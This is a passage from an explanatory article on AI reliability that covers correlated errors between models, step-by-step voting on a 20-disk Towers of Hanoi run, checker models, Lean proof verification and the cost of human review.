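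On the first leaderboard, when both models in a pair were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average. Random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%. On the second leaderboard, where most questions have ten options, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. One Google model and one from the company Writer agreed on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

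Some of this agreement has ordinary explanations. One wrong option is often more tempting than the others, for people too. And if the answer key is wrong, two models that both give the right answer are counted as making the same mistake, which would affect accurate models most. The study doesn't directly show how often a vote among models would fail, because that depends both on how often they are wrong on the same questions and on which wrong answers they choose.

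Still, the real rate for three models probably lies between 0.12% and 2%, so a developer shouldn't count on the lower figure. The rate may move towards 2% as models improve, because the remaining failures may increasingly be those that all good models share.

### A million steps without an error

The best evidence for voting comes from a puzzle called the Towers of Hanoi. The player must move a stack of disks of different sizes from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With *D* disks, this takes at least 2^*D* − 1 moves, which is 1,048,575 for 20 disks. In earlier research, leading models that had to write out the whole solution usually succeeded with up to five or six disks, but their success rate fell to zero beyond that.

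Meyerson and colleagues solved the 20-disk puzzle with gpt-4.1-mini, a small model that doesn't reason at length before answering. Their system worked like this:

1. For each move, it made new calls to the model. The prompt contained a strategy for the whole puzzle, the current positions of the disks and the previous move. The model had to give the next move and the positions after it.
2. It discarded any response that was longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, because such responses were more likely to be wrong.
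3. It collected at least three valid answers and kept asking until one answer was three votes ahead of every other.
4. It passed the winning positions on to the calls for the next move.

The finished solution contained no errors, even though the model was wrong in about one of every 1,000 short responses. Over more than three million calls, it probably made a few thousand mistakes, all of which were outvoted.

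If the right answer has probability *p* and competes with a single wrong one, it is the first to get *k* votes ahead with probability

*p*^*k* / (*p*^*k* + (1 − *p*)^*k*)

The table applies this to all the moves, with an error rate of 1 in 1,000 per answer.

| Lead needed to win the vote | Expected wrong moves in the whole puzzle | Chance of no wrong moves |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no real vote) | about 1,050 | practically zero |
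| 2 | about 1 | 35% |
| 3 | about 0.001 | 99.9% |

Each extra vote of lead divides the number of errors by about 1,000, so longer tasks need only slightly larger leads. By the same formula, a lead of four would be enough for a billion moves. The strongest argument for getting reliability from the surrounding system is that a cheap, fallible model completed a task that much more capable models had failed when working alone.

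Like ordinary majority voting, the method makes errors more likely when the model gives the same wrong move on most attempts, and requiring a larger lead then increases the chance of error further. Meyerson and colleagues therefore require steps small enough that the right answer is likely to come up and is at least as likely as any wrong one.

The errors must also be fairly independent. The researchers ran the model twice on the same 10,000 random steps, and no step went wrong in both runs. By the rule of three, up to about 3 steps in 10,000 could still have gone wrong every time, or about 300 in the full puzzle. The full run showed that there were none, but one step needed 18 rounds of voting, which showed that errors weren't entirely independent. When the researchers allowed long responses and repaired badly formatted ones, the first two votes were both wrong on far more steps than the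 one or two expected by chance. Discarding such responses removed some of these shared errors.

A short computer program can solve the puzzle without a language model. Meyerson and colleagues accept this and say they chose the puzzle to study how well a model carries out a very long series of steps. But the features that make the puzzle easy to program also make voting work: people had already divided it into steps, the strategy was known, and each step had one correct answer that a program could compare exactly. The researchers leave open how to divide other tasks automatically, and there is no obvious way to divide a merger or a diagnosis into a million steps.

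### Checking answers before release

A checker reviews an answer and decides whether to release it. Suppose 2% of a model's answers are wrong, and a checker catches 90% of the wrong answers but also rejects 5% of the right ones. Out of 10,000 answers:

| | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 9,800 right answers | 9,310 | 490 |
| 200 wrong answers | 20 | 180 |

Only 0.2% of all answers are now wrong and accepted, a tenth as many as before. In exchange, the system rejects about 5% of all answers even though they are right. Nearly three-quarters of the rejected answers are right, so a rejection doesn't mean that the answer was probably wrong.

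More checkers could increase reliability further if each caught errors the others missed. Four in a row, each catching 90% of the wrong answers that reach it, would let through only 2 wrong answers in a million, while rejecting about 19% of the right ones. But the errors that get past the first checker are likely to be the most convincing ones, and a similar second checker may miss them for the same reason.

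In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim and colleagues tested this by using one model's answers to mark the answers of others. The marking model passed wrong answers whenever it had made the same mistake, so it overstated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from the same company. When it got a question wrong, it also rejected stronger models' right answers. This understated their accuracy, and it means that a weak checker can discard some of the right answers a strong model gives.

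A checker is more useful if it has evidence that the first model didn't use. HalluHard's automatic judge, which reads the cited sources, matched the consensus of two human annotators on 87.9% of decisions about whether a source supports a claim. An older method that uses only short extracts from search results matched it on 81.8%. Both figures come from only about 120 claims, so the difference is about seven claims. Agreement of 87.9% is high enough to compare models that differ a lot, but far too low to certify that an assistant is 99.9% reliable.

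### Proofs and other exact tests

Mathematics has a much better checker. Lean is a programming language in which mathematicians can write a theorem and its proof so that a computer can verify every step. A small core program accepts a step only if it follows by fixed rules from what comes before. The check doesn't depend on whether a person or a language model wrote the proof, or on how convincing it sounds.

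With such a checker, a system can be reliable even if its model is not. If the model finds a valid proof on 1% of attempts, the system can keep trying until Lean accepts one, which takes 100 attempts on average. Within 459 attempts, there is a 99% chance of success. Failed attempts cost money but don't mislead anyone, and if no proof passes, the system can report that it found none.

Lean can't check that the formal statement means what the user intended. A theorem about all numbers that are greater than 5 and less than 3 is easy to prove, because there are no such numbers. If somebody reversed the two figures by mistake, Lean would still accept the proof. Lean also defines 3 − 5 as 0 for the natural numbers, so a statement that looks familiar may mean something unexpected. A person still has to read the statement, but it may be three lines long when the proof has thousands.

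Other tasks have partial tests, which leave more for somebody to check.

| Task | Available test | Errors that can get through |
|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | Proof checker | The statement isn't the one the user meant |
| Calculation | Calculator or short program | The wrong numbers or method went in |
| Software | Running it on test cases | Faults on inputs that nobody tried |
| Citation | Looking it up in an index | A real source that doesn't support the claim |
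| Summary of a document | Comparison with the document | Omissions and subtle misreadings |
| Legal or medical advice | Expert judgment | Anything the expert overlooks or also gets wrong |

Running the code is a good way to test for the programming errors that HalluHard counts. One of its examples calls a function named "read_jsonl" in the data library pandas, which has no such function. Running that line would immediately produce an error message, so a system that ran its code before showing it could catch the mistake without any judgment. But running the program wouldn't show whether it does what the user wanted.

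No program can check the answer to a question such as whether a settlement offer is fair. Another model can only give a second opinion, and a search for evidence returns sources that somebody has to interpret.

### What human review costs

When no exact test exists, the usual last resort is to have a person check the answer. In a study by Fan and colleagues, two postgraduate students took around ten hours to check about 120 claims from ten answers to research questions, because they had to understand the papers before they could judge the claims. If each student spent ten hours, that is about five minutes per claim.

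Suppose a service gives a million answers a day, each with one claim. If a person needed five minutes to check each claim, checking them all would take about 83,000 hours a day. That is more than 10,000 people working eight-hour shifts, too many for the operator of a free chatbot to pay.

Reviewers could instead look only at answers that an automatic checker rejects. With the checker in the example above, about 700 reviewers would be needed to check 67,000 answers a day. They could approve most of the good answers among these, but they would never see the 2,000 wrong answers that the checker had accepted. To estimate that number, the company would also have to review a random sample of accepted answers. A sample of 1,000 would take about 83 hours to review and typically contain two errors. That would give a rough idea of the error rate, but it wouldn't protect the users who got the other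 wrong answers.

Human reviewers also disagree. The two students agreed on whether a source supported a claim 92.5% of the time, so at least one of them was wrong on about one claim in 13. The students knew they were looking for errors, but a professional who has seen hundreds of good answers in a row may be less careful, as the previous section discussed.

Review is worthwhile when an answer takes much longer to produce than to check. A lawyer can look up a citation in a minute, and a mathematician can read a short formal statement before relying on a very long proof. Review is much less worthwhile when the reviewer has to redo the work, for example by reading a whole set of contracts to see whether the model missed one.

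### Tasks that can be nearly error-free

A system can get very close to zero errors on tasks with an exact test, such as formal proofs and many calculations. It can also do so on long routine processes if each step has one right answer and the model usually finds it. A narrow service can do about as well by giving only answers that staff have approved. Such systems may be slow or expensive, and they sometimes give no answer, but they rarely give a wrong one.

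A general chatbot can use these methods for the requests they suit, for example by passing sums to a calculator or running the code it writes. This helps, but it lowers the overall error rate less than one might expect. Suppose a chatbot is wrong on 1% of all requests, and its developer eliminates every error on nine-tenths of them. If the other tenth still has a 1% error rate, the overall error rate falls to 0.1%, so reliability rises from 99% to 99.9%. Any further gain has to come from the remaining tenth, where no exact test exists. In practice, exact tests surely exist for much less than nine-tenths of requests, since people also ask for advice, explanations and summaries.

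Many requests also combine parts that a program can check with parts that it can't. A tenant might ask how much of a £1,200 deposit the landlord has to return after deducting £300 for a damaged carpet. A calculator will confirm that the difference is £900, but it can't confirm that the landlord may charge for the carpet. That depends on the lease, the local law and whether the carpet was damaged or just worn, so the answer is only as reliable as the model's judgment of those.
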